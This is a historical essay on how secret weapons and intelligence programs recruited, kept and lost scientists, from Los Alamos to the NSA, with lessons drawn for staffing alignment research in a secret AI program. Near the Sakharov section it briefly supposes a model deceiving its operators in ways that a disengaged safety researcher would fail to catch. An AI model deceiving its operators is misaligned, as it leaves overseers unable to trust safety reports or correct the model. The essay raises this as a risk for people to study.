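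Fear of a German bomb was a strong motive, especially for scientists who had fled Europe, but some recruits did not share it. Robert Bacher, a Cornell physicist working on radar at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), described his doubts in the Nuclear Museum's *Robert Bacher’s Interview*, recorded in 1983. He had seen intelligence that German radar makers were producing fewer types of vacuum tube, which he took as a sign of severe shortages. He doubted that a country with such shortages could manage the huge industrial effort a bomb required. The war against Japan worried him more. He and his colleague Isidor Rabi gave the American bomb an even chance of being ready before the war ended. Speaking forty years later, Bacher warned that it is easy to make such memories too tidy. But if he remembered correctly, the war gave people with quite different fears a reason to join the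 same project.

Oppenheimer also relied on people he already knew. An isolated group needed "some warmth and trust in personal relations", he wrote, and he could be sure of that only with men he had worked with before. Many early recruits came from university teams whose bomb research he had been directing. Other teams joined as a group. Officials had just closed the uranium project at Princeton where Robert Wilson and his colleagues worked. Wilson called them "a research team without a problem", and they all signed up.

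Nobody had told Henry Smyth, who led the Princeton team, and he complained to James Conant. Conant was the president of Harvard and headed the National Defense Research Committee, which organized much of the country's war research. From then on, Conant asked the head of each institution before Oppenheimer approached the scientist. If the scientist hesitated, Conant or General Leslie Groves, the army engineer who ran the Manhattan Project, wrote to explain why the war effort required the sacrifice.

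Britain recruited in a similar way for Bletchley Park, its secret codebreaking center. Managers used contacts at Oxford and Cambridge, and early arrivals suggested friends and former students. Gordon Welchman, a Cambridge mathematician, brought in several people he knew, including the chess player Stuart Milner-Barry. Personal recommendations helped managers find unusual talent quickly without advertising the work, but did not guarantee loyalty. John Cairncross, a Cambridge graduate who worked at Bletchley, passed its secrets to the Soviet Union.

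### The argument over uniforms

Groves wanted Los Alamos to be a military laboratory with scientists serving as army officers. Oppenheimer agreed at first and went to an army base in San Francisco to begin applying for a commission. But in January 1943 he told Conant that only one of the men he had approached, Bacher, had agreed to come.

On January 30 Oppenheimer met Bacher, Rabi and two other physicists at the Biltmore Hotel in New York. Bacher asked who would have final authority over the laboratory, and it took some time to get an answer. When the physicists learned that they would be officers, Bacher recalled, "we were horrified". He and Rabi did not object to weapons work itself, since they were already developing radar for the military. They argued that military control would cause friction and damage morale, and that if a superior gave an order on a scientific question, the whole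 laboratory would have to obey. Oppenheimer warned Conant that physicists stuck together so closely that, under military control, the laboratory would lose people who had already planned to join, as well as the men from MIT.

On February 25 Groves and Conant wrote Oppenheimer a letter that he could show to recruits. In *Groves-Conant Letter to Oppenheimer* (1943), they promised that the laboratory would be strictly civilian during its first period, under a contract with the University of California. The scientific and engineering staff would become officers when the dangerous large-scale experiments began, no earlier than January 1, 1944, but no civilian would have to accept a commission. As scientific director, Oppenheimer would be responsible for keeping the civilian staff's work secret and would decide which secrecy precautions were necessary, while the army's commanding officer would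 run the guard force.

Bacher accepted and at the same time submitted his resignation, effective the day the laboratory became military. Hans Bethe, a Cornell physicist who shared his objections, also came. Rabi stayed at MIT and became a consultant. Groves never raised the subject again, and Bacher thought Groves had come to agree with the scientists. The difficulties that officials expected from civilian management did not appear, so they dropped the plan to make the laboratory military.

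This is good evidence that a few researchers can change the terms of a secret program, provided they bargain early. Oppenheimer had no laboratory yet and could not easily replace Bacher or Bethe, and both could stay in respected war work if he refused their demand. The demand was also easy to meet, because Groves could postpone the uniforms without slowing the bomb. Alignment researchers who asked for the power to halt a training run would be asking for something that might delay the program by months. The physicists wanted authority over how to do the work, but they did not ask for a say in how the government used the result.

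### How many accepted

Of the 33 physicists Oppenheimer set out to recruit, 15 (about 45 percent) came to Los Alamos, Seidel reports. Oppenheimer remembered that most of the people he talked to came. Both accounts could be right if some of the 33 never got a proper offer, or if he was also thinking of the many younger scientists who came with their teams. But he was writing eleven years later in defense of his record, so Seidel's count is probably the better guide for senior physicists.

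Not all of the 18 who did not come were refusing secret weapons work. Ernest Lawrence, who was separating uranium for the bomb at Berkeley, would not release Franz Kurie. John Van Vleck stayed at Harvard even though Conant was its president, but he had helped with the early bomb calculations and later served on a committee that reviewed the laboratory's program. The 45 percent mixes personal refusals with employers' decisions and covers only the people Oppenheimer most wanted, so it is a poor estimate of the acceptance rate for scientists in general.

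### Open discussion behind a fence

Groves normally protected secrets by dividing the work into compartments, which Oppenheimer thought had already delayed the bomb. In *Oppenheimer’s Invitation to Fermi* (1943), he told the physicist Enrico Fermi that the laboratory needed a long opening conference partly because information had been "so highly compartmentalized". Physicists, chemists and engineers would have to solve problems that couldn't be divided up in advance because nobody yet knew what they were.

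Groves and Oppenheimer settled on open discussion inside the laboratory and much tighter control around it. Guards patrolled the remote mesa, censors read the mail, and officials monitored telephone calls. Staff could leave only for the clearest reasons and knew that agents might follow them. Inside, Oppenheimer encouraged scientists to discuss the whole problem and held a weekly colloquium for scientific staff despite Groves's misgivings. This arrangement also appealed to recruits, many of whom had seen compartmentalization obstruct other war research.

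Edward Condon, a Westinghouse physicist who became Oppenheimer's deputy, soon resigned over Groves's policy on compartments. Bacher added that Condon's and Groves's temperaments clashed. At the Manhattan Project's laboratory in Chicago, which worked on plutonium, the physicist Leo Szilard complained that compartments slowed the research by keeping apart people who needed each other's ideas.

Los Alamos is the best precedent for alignment research under secrecy because it shows that officials can let scientists see a whole problem without letting them publish. In return for that access, the staff gave up much of their private lives. The access also increased what one disloyal insider could learn. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who came with the British mission, gave the Soviet Union detailed information about the plutonium bomb. Theodore Hall, an American citizen, also passed secrets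 from Los Alamos.

### Clearance under wartime pressure

Manhattan Project officials cleared people whom a modern clearance system would exclude or delay for months. Fermi, Emilio Segrè and Bruno Rossi came from Italy, an enemy country until September 1943. Scientists from Germany, Austria and Hungary also worked at Los Alamos, some without American citizenship. The British mission, led by the physicist James Chadwick, included refugees whom British officials had already vetted. Groves interviewed one member, Joseph Rotblat, before admitting him, because Rotblat was a Polish citizen and refused to become British or American.

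Groves also made exceptions for scientists whose politics raised doubts. He overrode his security officers and ordered them to clear Oppenheimer, who had given money to causes through Communist channels and whose wife and brother had belonged to the Communist Party. Oppenheimer wrote that past Communist ties did not necessarily disqualify anyone whose integrity he and his colleagues trusted. David Hawkins, who became the project's official historian, had left the party in 1940, according to the Nuclear Museum, and joined Los Alamos three years later. But security officers blocked the transfer of David Bohm, one of Oppenheimer's former students.

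*The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)*, by Alex Wellerstein, reproduces a letter in which Groves explained these decisions to David Lilienthal, head of the new civilian Atomic Energy Commission, which was about to take over the nuclear program. Groves admitted that he had cleared people despite "considerable doubt as to their character, associations, and absolute loyalty". Some had vital knowledge, and others had started work before investigators finished checking them. He now saw no reason why the commission could not remove these people.

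Lilienthal replied that Groves could not have considered these people very dangerous, since he had kept them long after Hiroshima. Wellerstein thinks each man was trying to leave the other with the blame. Whatever Groves's motive, the letter shows that officials who had accepted these scientists because they needed them could become much stricter once the need had passed. Oppenheimer discovered this when he lost his clearance in 1954, and a foreign alignment researcher who joined under a special waiver would run the same risk.

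### Refusal and protest

Few scientists with the right skills refused outright on moral grounds. The best-known case is Lise Meitner, an Austrian physicist living in Sweden, who declined to join the British team bound for Los Alamos because she wanted nothing to do with a bomb. Her nephew Otto Frisch, with whom she had given the first physical explanation of nuclear fission, did go to Los Alamos.

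People usually name Rotblat as the scientist who left Los Alamos for reasons of conscience. In a 1998 interview, quoted in a reader's comment on Wellerstein's article, he said he had joined because he feared a German bomb. Soon after he arrived in early 1944, he saw how enormous the American effort was and realized that Germany was unlikely to match it. He stayed, unhappily, in case the Germans found a shortcut. Late that year Chadwick told him that the Germans had given up. Rotblat asked to leave within days and left in December.

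Wellerstein reports a more complicated version from Rotblat's biographer Andrew Brown. Groves was in a dispute with Britain over French scientists who had worked on the project and wanted to see their old boss, a Communist, in newly liberated Paris. Chadwick could simplify the situation by removing non-British scientists from his mission, and Brown concludes that Chadwick partly pushed Rotblat out. Rotblat also had family trapped in Poland, and he acknowledged leaving personal matters out of his published account. So even the most famous resignation of conscience is hard to classify, and it took Rotblat most of a year to resign.

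Scientists protested inside the project more often than they left it, especially at Chicago, where the main work was finished earlier than elsewhere. In the summer of 1945 a committee led by the physicist James Franck argued against a surprise nuclear attack on Japan, predicted an arms race, and proposed demonstrating the bomb first. Szilard then gathered dozens of signatures from Chicago colleagues for a petition asking President Truman not to use the bomb on Japan unless he had published surrender terms and Japan had rejected them. Officials ordered the attacks anyway, and there is no sign that Truman read the petition beforehand.

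The scientists who protested knew far more than any outsider, but they could not appeal to the public because the work was secret. With the bomb nearly complete, they also had little left to bargain with. Bacher had won his concession two years earlier by threatening to withhold work that Groves still needed. An alignment researcher who joins a secret program to influence how the state uses its AI may likewise find that their objections count for less once the system works.

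### Who left before August 1945, and who left after

Few senior scientists left Los Alamos during the war. Condon left early, as did Felix Bloch, a Stanford physicist who moved to radar work. Bacher remembered others leaving promptly after the first conference but could not name them. The small number of departures probably makes people look more content than they were, because many could not leave. The army assigned enlisted soldiers with scientific or technical training to the laboratory, and about 1,600 of them were awaiting discharge after the war. If Oppenheimer's total of almost 4,000 staff includes them, as it probably does, about 40 percent of the staff were soldiers who could not resign.

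Civilians could resign, but a young man who did might lose his draft deferment. Groves and Conant had promised project staff the same treatment on deferment as other war researchers. Rossi Lomanitz, a former student of Oppenheimer's who worked on the bomb project at Berkeley, ended up in the army in 1943 and wrote to ask for help returning to the project.

Scientists left Los Alamos quickly after Japan surrendered in August 1945. Edith Truslow and Ralph Carlisle Smith's *Manhattan District History* (1961) lists the eight who led the laboratory's technical divisions at the end of the war, including Bethe, Bacher, Fermi and Wilson. All eight had left by February 8, 1946. Oppenheimer had resigned as director in October. The enlisted scientists had lost interest in the work and mostly wanted to go home. According to Y-12's *Nuclear testing continues*, many had interrupted their degrees, and Norris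 Bradbury, the new director, wrote to Groves several times in 1946 about the loss of technical staff.

The total fell by about two-thirds, to 1,200 employees in 1946, according to Los Alamos Science (1983). This drop doesn't show how many people chose to leave, because Bradbury had expected to cut the laboratory to roughly a third of its wartime size. Soldiers were leaving the barracks, and their civilian replacements would need family houses, which were scarce. The loss of all the division heads is better evidence of what people did once they were free to choose.

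Scientists left Los Alamos after the war for several reasons. Universities were rebuilding and offered large raises to physicists, whose reputation had never been higher, while wartime controls still limited salaries at the laboratory. Some staff no longer wanted to work on weapons, and nobody could tell them what the laboratory was for. Others found living conditions intolerable when the water pipes froze for several weeks in early 1946. The Department of Energy's *Los Alamos After the War* dates the low point in morale and staffing to that February.

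Bradbury found other ways to keep people once patriotism no longer did. He waived the salary rules case by case until officials approved a better pay scale in February. He offered extra pay for work on the nuclear tests at Bikini Atoll, which few scientists found interesting. The laboratory had been paying for people's journeys home whenever they left, but he ended this for anyone leaving after August 1946, which forced the undecided to decide. Some stayed despite higher offers elsewhere, because they liked the work or the mountains or thought the country needed them. Truslow and Smith found that more of the senior people who left were willing to consult on weapons than were firmly opposed.

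The laboratory survived without its most famous scientists because their deputies and colleagues knew the work, and the bombs tested at Bikini in 1946 performed almost exactly as earlier ones had. This is less reassuring for a secret AI program, because a model can become more capable while fewer people are checking whether it is safe. Managers might see the progress and conclude that they could do without the alignment researchers who had left.

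### How far the comparison with AI holds

Gibbons notes that Chris Wright, the US energy secretary, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. But Oppenheimer recruited during a declared war, when scientists could see what defeat would mean, even if they disagreed about whether Germany could build a bomb. American officials now describe China as a rival in AI, but the two countries are not at war, and many researchers have Chinese colleagues or relatives. Researchers can also test the models that Chinese companies publish to judge how close the race is. A military crisis could change researchers' attitudes quickly, as Pearl Harbor did in 1941, but a program that began in peacetime could not count on one.

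In 1943 nearly every employer competing for physicists was also working for the war effort, often under contracts that Conant helped to oversee, so he could ask for a person's release. The project generally paid scientists what they already earned, and many were on leave from universities that expected them back. Alignment researchers work for private employers with their own reasons to keep them, and moving from an AI company to an agency would mean a very large pay cut. Placing an existing AI company under secrecy would be closer to the wartime arrangement, because staff could keep their pay and colleagues. But they could still leave for a university or another company without risking being drafted.

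The physicists also expected to go home after the war, and the departures of 1945 and 1946 suggest that many would not have accepted otherwise. A secret AI program would have no obvious end date, because each new model would need testing and a government that feared a rival would have reason to continue after the first success. Its recruits would be more like the scientists Bradbury tried to keep in 1946 than those Oppenheimer recruited in 1943.

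Personal trust and interesting problems could attract researchers to a secret AI program as well as they attracted scientists to the atomic bomb project. The alignment field is small enough for a respected leader to know many of the people a program would need, and a few early acceptances or refusals could sway the rest, as Oppenheimer feared would happen with the physicists.

Clearance rules would be harder to relax than they were in 1943. The citizenship rule rests largely on a presidential order, so a president could probably relax it for some AI work. But officials would have to defend each exception knowing that Fuchs spied for the Soviet Union, and without a war to justify the risk.

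## Weapons laboratories and intelligence agencies since 1946

Most of the scientists who left Los Alamos in 1945 and 1946 were going home after the war. The scientists American weapons laboratories and intelligence agencies tried to hire afterward could choose universities or companies instead, as alignment researchers can now. Some disliked secrecy itself, some objected to the purpose of the work, and some distrusted the officials who enforced the security rules. Most cases involve more than one of these reasons, along with ordinary complaints about pay and management.

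### Rebuilding Los Alamos

The laboratory's Theoretical Division, which did the basic design of the weapons, shrank from more than 30 scientists to eight in 1946. Bethe, who had led the division during the war, included secrecy among the reasons in *Observations on the Development of the H-Bomb* (1982). Most of the scientists had first done secret work during the war, and they preferred to exchange ideas freely with colleagues at home and abroad. Bethe wrote the essay in 1954, but officials kept it secret until about 1980.

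The departures weakened the American arsenal. According to a Department of Energy history, the Army concluded that Los Alamos had temporarily lost the ability to keep the implosion bomb, the more complex design used at Nagasaki, ready for war, and concentrated for a while on the simpler Hiroshima design, which wasted scarce uranium. The two implosion bombs tested at Bikini that summer worked, but Carson Mark, who later ran the Theoretical Division, told Los Alamos Science that they were a significant share of the stockpile. At the time, the United States was offering to place the bomb under international control, and few people outside the program knew how shaky the supply was.

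Los Alamos recovered partly by bringing back former staff as consultants, some for months at a time. Bethe thought Soviet resistance to international control influenced their willingness to return as much as any other reason. New staff came from the universities, where the largest physics graduate programs had grown from about 50 students before the war to 100 or 200. The Theoretical Division grew from 22 scientists to 35 during 1950 and passed 50 by 1954, when the laboratory had 3,000 employees. A state that lost most of its alignment researchers could also train new ones, but Los Alamos took about four years to recover, and by then the Soviet Union had its own bomb.

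### Refusing to build the hydrogen bomb

The physicist Edward Teller had wanted since 1942 to build a hydrogen bomb, which would be about a thousand times more powerful than the Hiroshima bomb. After the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, he asked Bethe to return to Los Alamos full-time and work on it. Bethe refused because he strongly opposed building a weapon of that size, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory. The Atomic Energy Commission's scientific advisers, led by Oppenheimer, also recommended against an all-out effort. On January 31, 1950, Truman announced that the United States would try to build the bomb anyway.

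Bethe joined the work that summer. He explained in *Testimony in the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer* that he mainly hoped to prove a hydrogen bomb was impossible, which would have made both countries safer. Then, in early 1951, Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a design that looked workable. Bethe decided that if such a bomb was possible, the United States should have it first, and he was at Los Alamos in early 1952 when the theorists solved the main remaining problems. *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989) says he joined only after the 1951 discovery, but Bethe gave the earlier date both in his essay and under oath.

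An alignment researcher might join a secret program for a similar reason, hoping to prove that a planned model could not be made safe. If the proof failed, the researcher could end up helping to build the model, much as Bethe joined to find a reason to stop the bomb project and ended up helping to complete it. He did not betray his principles, because he had always said that he would help if the Soviet Union might get the bomb first.

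John Wheeler, a Princeton physicist, did not want to join either. He changed his mind in Copenhagen, when the physicist Niels Bohr asked him whether he imagined that Europe would be free of Soviet control without the bomb. At Los Alamos he was dismayed by how few theorists had come. He wrote in April 1951 that, "seeing that the men won't come to the work," he would take the work to them, and he set up a second group at Princeton. The mathematician John von Neumann and the astrophysicist Lyman Spitzer helped him. He most wanted Richard Feynman, his former student and a wartime member of the Theoretical Division. Wheeler told Feynman that he saw at least a 40 percent chance of war by September, but Feynman, who had planned to spend the year in Brazil, declined. A second site could help recruit people who disliked living at Los Alamos, but not those who disliked the bomb or preferred other physics.

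Nobody appears to have counted the refusals, and the program succeeded without the people who stayed away. Los Alamos worked a six-day week from March 1950 and tested the first full-scale hydrogen device, called Mike, on November 1, 1952. Whether the refusals delayed the program is still open to argument. Teller told the 1954 hearing on Oppenheimer's clearance that if Oppenheimer had given the project moral support in 1945, many scientists would have stayed and the bomb would have come about four years sooner. Bethe replied that more people could not have sped up the work in 1950, because the program lacked a sound idea. It also needed faster computers and better atomic bombs to set off the reaction. Each man was defending his own side, but Ulam's 1950 calculations support Bethe, because they showed that the 1946 calculations by Teller's group were wrong.

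Still, Bethe conceded that scientists were perhaps the scarcest resource in the first years after the war. With more of them, he wrote, the laboratory might have known by the fall of 1949 that the original design would probably fail, and Truman would have had that information before he committed the country. The shortage may have hurt the program's speed less than its ability to catch its own mistake, and catching mistakes is much of what a secret AI program would want alignment researchers to do.

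The people who had stayed at Los Alamos also saw the project differently from those who had left. When Bethe visited around April 1, 1950, to defend the advisers' position, he met "almost universal hostility". The whole laboratory seemed enthusiastic about the project. Some of that enthusiasm was loyalty to a decision the president had already made, but it also fits the prediction that a program staffed by people willing to work on it will contain few skeptics.

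### The pledge against Star Wars

In 1983 President Reagan proposed the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which critics called Star Wars, to shield the United States from nuclear missiles. In the spring of 1985 the Pentagon began aggressively recruiting university scientists, and it quickly received about 3,000 inquiries. Opponents responded with a written pledge, whose text the American Physical Society published, "neither to solicit nor accept SDI funds". They argued that university participation would make a dubious program respectable and help it win money from Congress.

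After a year, 6,500 people had signed the pledge against SDI, including 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Scientists’ ‘Star Wars’ Protests Not Likely to Cripple Program*. The signers included 57 percent of the faculty in the country's top 20 physics departments, and the total later reached nearly 7,000. Kogut, in *Say No to a 'Dumb, Dangerous' Program*, gave the overriding reason as the belief that SDI would make nuclear war more likely while offering only imaginary protection. As an organizer, he had an interest in presenting the signers as united. But the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of SDI, paid for telephone interviews with 549 randomly chosen physicists, who opposed the program by nearly two to one, according to Physics Today (1986). The signers were therefore not an unrepresentative minority.

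The program survived this opposition. Lisbeth Gronlund, one of the pledge's organizers, conceded that "there are lots of people still willing to work on it", and James Ionson, a chief scientist at the Pentagon, dismissed the signers as irrelevant to the program. The government kept funding SDI until 1993, when the Clinton administration renamed it and narrowed its goals. Much of the work took place at weapons laboratories and defense contractors, where few people had signed the pledge, and many signers would never have applied for SDI money. Since the pledge was partly aimed at Congress, it may have reduced the program's budget more than its staff, but its influence on Congress is hard to separate from that of other critics.

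American physics had tens of thousands of practitioners, so even if only a third were willing to work on missile defense, the Pentagon could choose among thousands. A third of the roughly 1,000 alignment researchers would be a few hundred people, before citizenship rules and background investigations reduced the number. A boycott as popular as the SDI pledge would therefore do much more harm to a secret AI program than to missile defense, provided that the signers kept their promise when the program offered them jobs.

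### Oppenheimer's clearance

In November 1953 William Borden, a former congressional staff member, accused Oppenheimer of being a Soviet spy, partly because Oppenheimer had opposed the hydrogen bomb. In December Bradbury told Mark to stop discussing the laboratory's work with Oppenheimer, so Los Alamos lost his advice months before his closed hearing in April and May 1954. According to Galison and Bernstein, all eight witnesses against him had supported the hydrogen bomb in 1949. On May 27 the hearing board recommended revoking his clearance, and on June 29 the Atomic Energy Commission agreed by four votes to one, according to Physics Today.

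Fred Ribe, a physicist at Los Alamos, immediately wrote a one-page letter of protest to President Eisenhower and the commissioners. It gathered 282 signatures in a day and 492 in all, more than half of the scientific staff, according to a Federation of American Scientists newsletter. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The petition that sought to clear Oppenheimer's name* puts the total at 494, including Ribe's.

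Yet the signers went on working. Mark recalled that the case damaged personal relationships but "didn't affect the Lab's work". Some colleagues would not associate with Teller for years, because he had testified that he would rather see the country's vital interests in other hands. George Cowan, a chemist, remembered a group of indignant scientists confronting Lewis Strauss, the commission's chairman, who flattered them and won them over in about ten minutes. Mark and Cowan told these stories almost thirty years later, and both had stayed, so they are unlikely to know how many young physicists decided never to apply. But they would have remembered a wave of resignations.

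The signers could protest without losing much. Officials had punished a famous adviser in Princeton, but the signers' own jobs, laboratory director and research were unchanged. Revoking the security clearance of an AI company's head of alignment would affect the signers more directly, since the people protesting might work for him.

### Wen Ho Lee and the polygraph

In March 1999 Los Alamos fired Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwanese-born American scientist, after news reports had described him as a suspected Chinese spy. Prosecutors charged him with 59 counts of mishandling nuclear weapons data, but never with espionage. He spent months in jail without bail, isolated for most of each day. The government then dropped all but one count, and Lee admitted that he had improperly downloaded classified data, according to CBS News. A later Justice Department review called the investigation "deeply and fundamentally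 flawed", though it rejected the claim that investigators had singled him out because of his race.

Democracy Now! reported that two scholarly groups, the Association for Asian American Studies and Asian Pacific Americans in Higher Education, urged Asian American scientists not to work at the national laboratories. The laboratories were vulnerable to a boycott because Asians and Asian Americans earned more than a quarter of science and technology doctorates at the country's top universities, according to Salon's *Secret costs* (2000). In February 2000, no Chinese graduate students applied for the top postdoctoral fellowships at Los Alamos. Before the Wen Ho Lee case, about half of the ten finalists would have been ethnic Chinese. Iris Chang gives these figures in a book extract published by Seton Hall University. Chang sympathized with Lee, but the application count doesn't depend on her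 view of the case.

The fellowships involved a handful of people a year, so the number lost was small, but the fall was nearly total. It is also unusually easy to explain, because the laboratories were as secret in 2000 as in 1998 and still designed nuclear weapons, while Chinese scientists' expectations of how officials would treat them had changed. The laboratories also lost people whose work had no obvious connection to weapons. One of the scientists who left Los Alamos after the case, Feng Gai, was an expert on proteins that may be involved in Alzheimer's disease. An AI program that surrounded a secret core with open research could lose people from both parts if officials mishandled one case.

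The government's remedy probably made matters worse. The Lee case led Congress to require polygraph screening at the Energy Department, according to the National Academies' *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), which concluded that the test was too inaccurate to rely on for screening employees. Energy Secretary Bill Richardson warned in June 1999 that young scientists might find the laboratories "excessively restrictive", and said that one senior Chinese American scientist at Los Alamos had already quit because of the suspicious atmosphere, the Los Angeles Times (1999) reported.

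The weapons program continued to find the specialists it needed. GAO later judged the contractors' efforts to recruit and keep people with critical skills at the nuclear weapons sites "generally effective". Because that finding covers the weapons workforce as a whole, it does not rule out a lasting loss of Chinese American applicants whom the laboratories replaced with others.

### The 2004 shutdown

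On July 16, 2004, Peter Nanos, the director of Los Alamos, suspended the laboratory's operations over safety and security concerns, including a computer drive believed to be missing and to hold classified information. The drive had never been lost, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Head of Troubled Los Alamos Lab Resigns* (2005). Parts of the weapons program stayed closed until January 31, and the stoppage cost $4 million to $5 million a day, according to Physics Today.

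Many scientists thought Nanos had overreacted and insulted them. Brad Lee Holian, a theoretical physicist who had worked at the laboratory for 32 years, objected to the director's description of the staff as "arrogant butthead cowboys". Morale stayed low after work resumed, and Nanos resigned in 2005. There is no public count of how many scientists left because of the shutdown. Under Nanos, the laboratory did restart production of plutonium pits, the cores of nuclear weapons, so his tenure was not a failure by the government's main measure.

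For a research program, the six months of lost time matter as much as any resignations. Nearly everyone at Los Alamos had followed the rules, yet they all lost time because officials believed somebody had broken them. Alignment researchers in a secret program would face the same risk, and their safety testing would fall behind if a security inquiry halted it while managers let model training continue.

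### The National Security Agency after 2013

In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), gave journalists documents that revealed how much of the world's communications the agency collected. Recruiters soon had to defend the practice. GBH (2015) profiled Daniel Swann, a computer science student at Johns Hopkins University who had grown up near the agency's headquarters and once expected to work there or for a defense contractor. His story shows that students were thinking about the leaks, but one student's case is weak evidence about the number of applicants.

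Agency officials put annual attrition at 5.6 percent among specialists in science, technology and mathematics, and at 8 or 9 percent among hackers and staff of the agency's round-the-clock operations center, according to a Washington Post report reprinted by the Virginia Gazette (2018). Ellison Anne Williams, a former senior researcher who left in 2016 to found a data security company, called the departures something like an "epidemic". More than ten of her employees also came from the agency.

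A 5.6 percent annual attrition rate is low by the standards of private employers, but if it stayed constant, 56 percent of a group of specialists would remain after ten years (0.944 to the tenth power). At 8.5 percent, only 41 percent would. The averages also don't show who left. Williams complained that the agency was losing its strongest people, and if that was true, even a modest rate could do serious damage.

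The timing and the stated reasons suggest that Snowden's revelations were not the main cause of the departures. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, people close to the agency said it had lost several hundred hackers, engineers and data scientists since 2015, two years after the leaks. They blamed a reorganization, disappointing leadership and low pay. The security expert Bruce Schneier argued in *NSA Morale* (2018) that much more damage came from a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers, which began publishing the agency's own hacking tools in 2016. He expected the recovery to take most of a decade. Officials called the departures' effect on national security significant, but the agency would not say how many posts were vacant, so outsiders cannot tell how much of its work suffered.

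### What kept scientists in secret laboratories

Despite these disputes, many scientists spent whole careers in secret work. Richard Baker, a metallurgist, worked at Los Alamos from 1943 to 1981. Louis Rosen, a physicist, arrived in 1944 and was still running a research facility there in 1983. Laboratory histories overrepresent people like them because they stayed, but their accounts show what the laboratories offered that other employers did not.

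The scientific problems and the equipment helped attract researchers. Nobody else in the country could work with plutonium on the same scale, and Los Alamos was the first customer for several generations of IBM computers. Rosen recalled that scientists only had to decide what they needed to measure, because the money was available. A secret AI program could offer a similar attraction if it had more computing power than AI companies, or models that nobody outside could study.

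The laboratories also gave scientists a professional life within classified work. Westwick (2000), in *Secret Science*, describes a "classified community" with its own secret conferences, publications and interlocking committees, through which American scientists adjusted to secrecy for practical and patriotic reasons. Intelligence agencies and military forces have long had secret journals too. The NSA and its partners started a peer-reviewed one for research on computer security, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A Forum for Classified Research on Cybersecurity*. These outlets can give researchers criticism and recognition from their peers, which scientists otherwise want extra pay to give up, but they cannot give researchers a reputation outside the classified community. The NSA withheld even some of the article titles, so an author who applied for a university job might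 have nothing to list.

Some research could be published openly. According to Manley (1950) in *Secret science*, scientists in the atomic program helped decide what to declassify, although he admitted that the process was mysterious and aggravating for authors who had to wait. Bradbury insisted on basic research alongside weapons work, and the basic research proved useful for both. Instruments that Rosen's group had built to study nuclear reactions later measured the hydrogen bomb tests. Open-ended research could also draw people away from the main task. One summer in the early 1950s, Mark brought in a distinguished group of consultants, hoping they would work on weapons, but to his disgust they all studied controlled fusion instead.

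Scientists had unusual influence as well. For the first four or five years, Mark said, officials in Washington knew so little about nuclear weapons that they asked for the laboratory's plans or accepted them. That influence shrank in the mid-1950s as officials learned more. Scientists could also change laboratories without leaving secret work. When Teller decided in 1951 that Los Alamos was mismanaging the hydrogen bomb, he quit and campaigned for a rival laboratory, which opened at Livermore, California, the next year. A national AI program with a single site would not offer that option.

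Daily life mattered at Los Alamos. After the water pipes froze in early 1946, Groves paid for better housing and services. Bradbury and his wife gave a party for new employees about every two months, and people were still mentioning the parties years later (Bartman 2024, *Norris Bradbury, the man who made Los Alamos*). The town had a fence around it until 1957.

The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson, who did fieldwork at Livermore near the end of the Cold War, argued in *Nuclear Rites* (1996) that the long wait for a clearance and the later work toward a nuclear test served as initiations. Through them, new scientists came to feel part of a community and to see their work as a way of preventing war. Such loyalty would help a secret AI program keep its staff. It could also make alignment researchers slower to believe that their own program was dangerous, since their friends, status and sense of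 purpose would depend on it.

### Closed cities and Sakharov

The Soviet Union relied much more on preventing people from leaving. It put its nuclear weapons laboratories in closed cities, which were left off public maps and surrounded by guarded fences. The first, at Sarov, was code-named Arzamas-16. Residents had better food, housing and pay than most Soviet citizens, but they needed permission to travel, and a scientist who wanted to quit had no independent employer to go to. The program succeeded, testing an atomic bomb in 1949 and its first true hydrogen bomb in November 1955.

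Andrei Sakharov, one of the main designers of that bomb, worked at Sarov for eighteen years. He wrote in his memoirs that nobody had asked whether he wanted to take part, although he threw himself into the work and believed at the time that his country needed it. In the late 1950s, alarmed by radioactive fallout, he began urging Soviet leaders to limit tests. His position gave him access to ministers that no outside critic had, but they were free to ignore him. In 1962 he tried and failed to stop a test that he considered a needless duplicate.

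In 1968 an essay by Andrei Sakharov calling for intellectual freedom and cooperation with the West circulated unofficially and then appeared abroad. Soviet officials removed him from secret work. When he won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1975, they refused to let him collect it, saying he knew state secrets, and in 1980 they exiled him to the city of Gorky for almost seven years. Oppenheimer, by comparison, lost his clearance but kept his academic post in Princeton.

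Sakharov's case shows that barring scientists from leaving does not prevent dissent, even among people with every privilege the state can offer. It also shows how little dissent achieves when managers know that the critic can't leave. Barring exit might retain alignment researchers, but it suits bomb design better than alignment research, because a test explosion reveals whether the designers did their job. If an alignment researcher who wanted to leave stopped looking hard for signs that a model was deceiving its operators, the resulting reports would look just like reports on a safe model.

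### Which cause cost the most

The largest documented loss came in 1946, when more than 70 percent of the Theoretical Division left, mostly because the war had ended. According to Bethe, secrecy also contributed. Yet the division grew to more than 50 scientists under the same secrecy within eight years, which suggests that secrecy mainly affects who applies. Many of the wartime staff had accepted it only for the emergency, while people who had chosen it could live with it.

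Moral objection produced by far the most documented refusals. It did not stop SDI or the hydrogen bomb, because each program could find enough other people. Its full effect on recruitment is hard to measure, since a physicist who ignored a recruiter's letter appears in no record.

Mistreatment by security officials drove away far fewer scientists, but the evidence of cause is the strongest. Chinese applications for the Los Alamos fellowships fell to zero after officials mishandled the Lee case, and nothing else about the laboratory had changed enough to explain the drop. The later survey of Chinese-origin scientists after the China Initiative supports the same conclusion. About 490 people protested in the Oppenheimer case, but there was no visible exodus. Officials had attacked one man for his opinions and associations, whereas many Chinese scientists concluded from the Lee case that any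 of them could be the next suspect.

The largest reported peacetime loss of staff was at the NSA, where several hundred technical specialists left, mostly over pay, leadership and a reorganization. These complaints also arise in work that isn't secret. A secret AI program that persuaded its alignment researchers that its purpose was sound and treated its foreign-born staff fairly could still lose those researchers to a company that paid them better and managed them well.

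## AI researchers who left, stayed or refused over classified contracts

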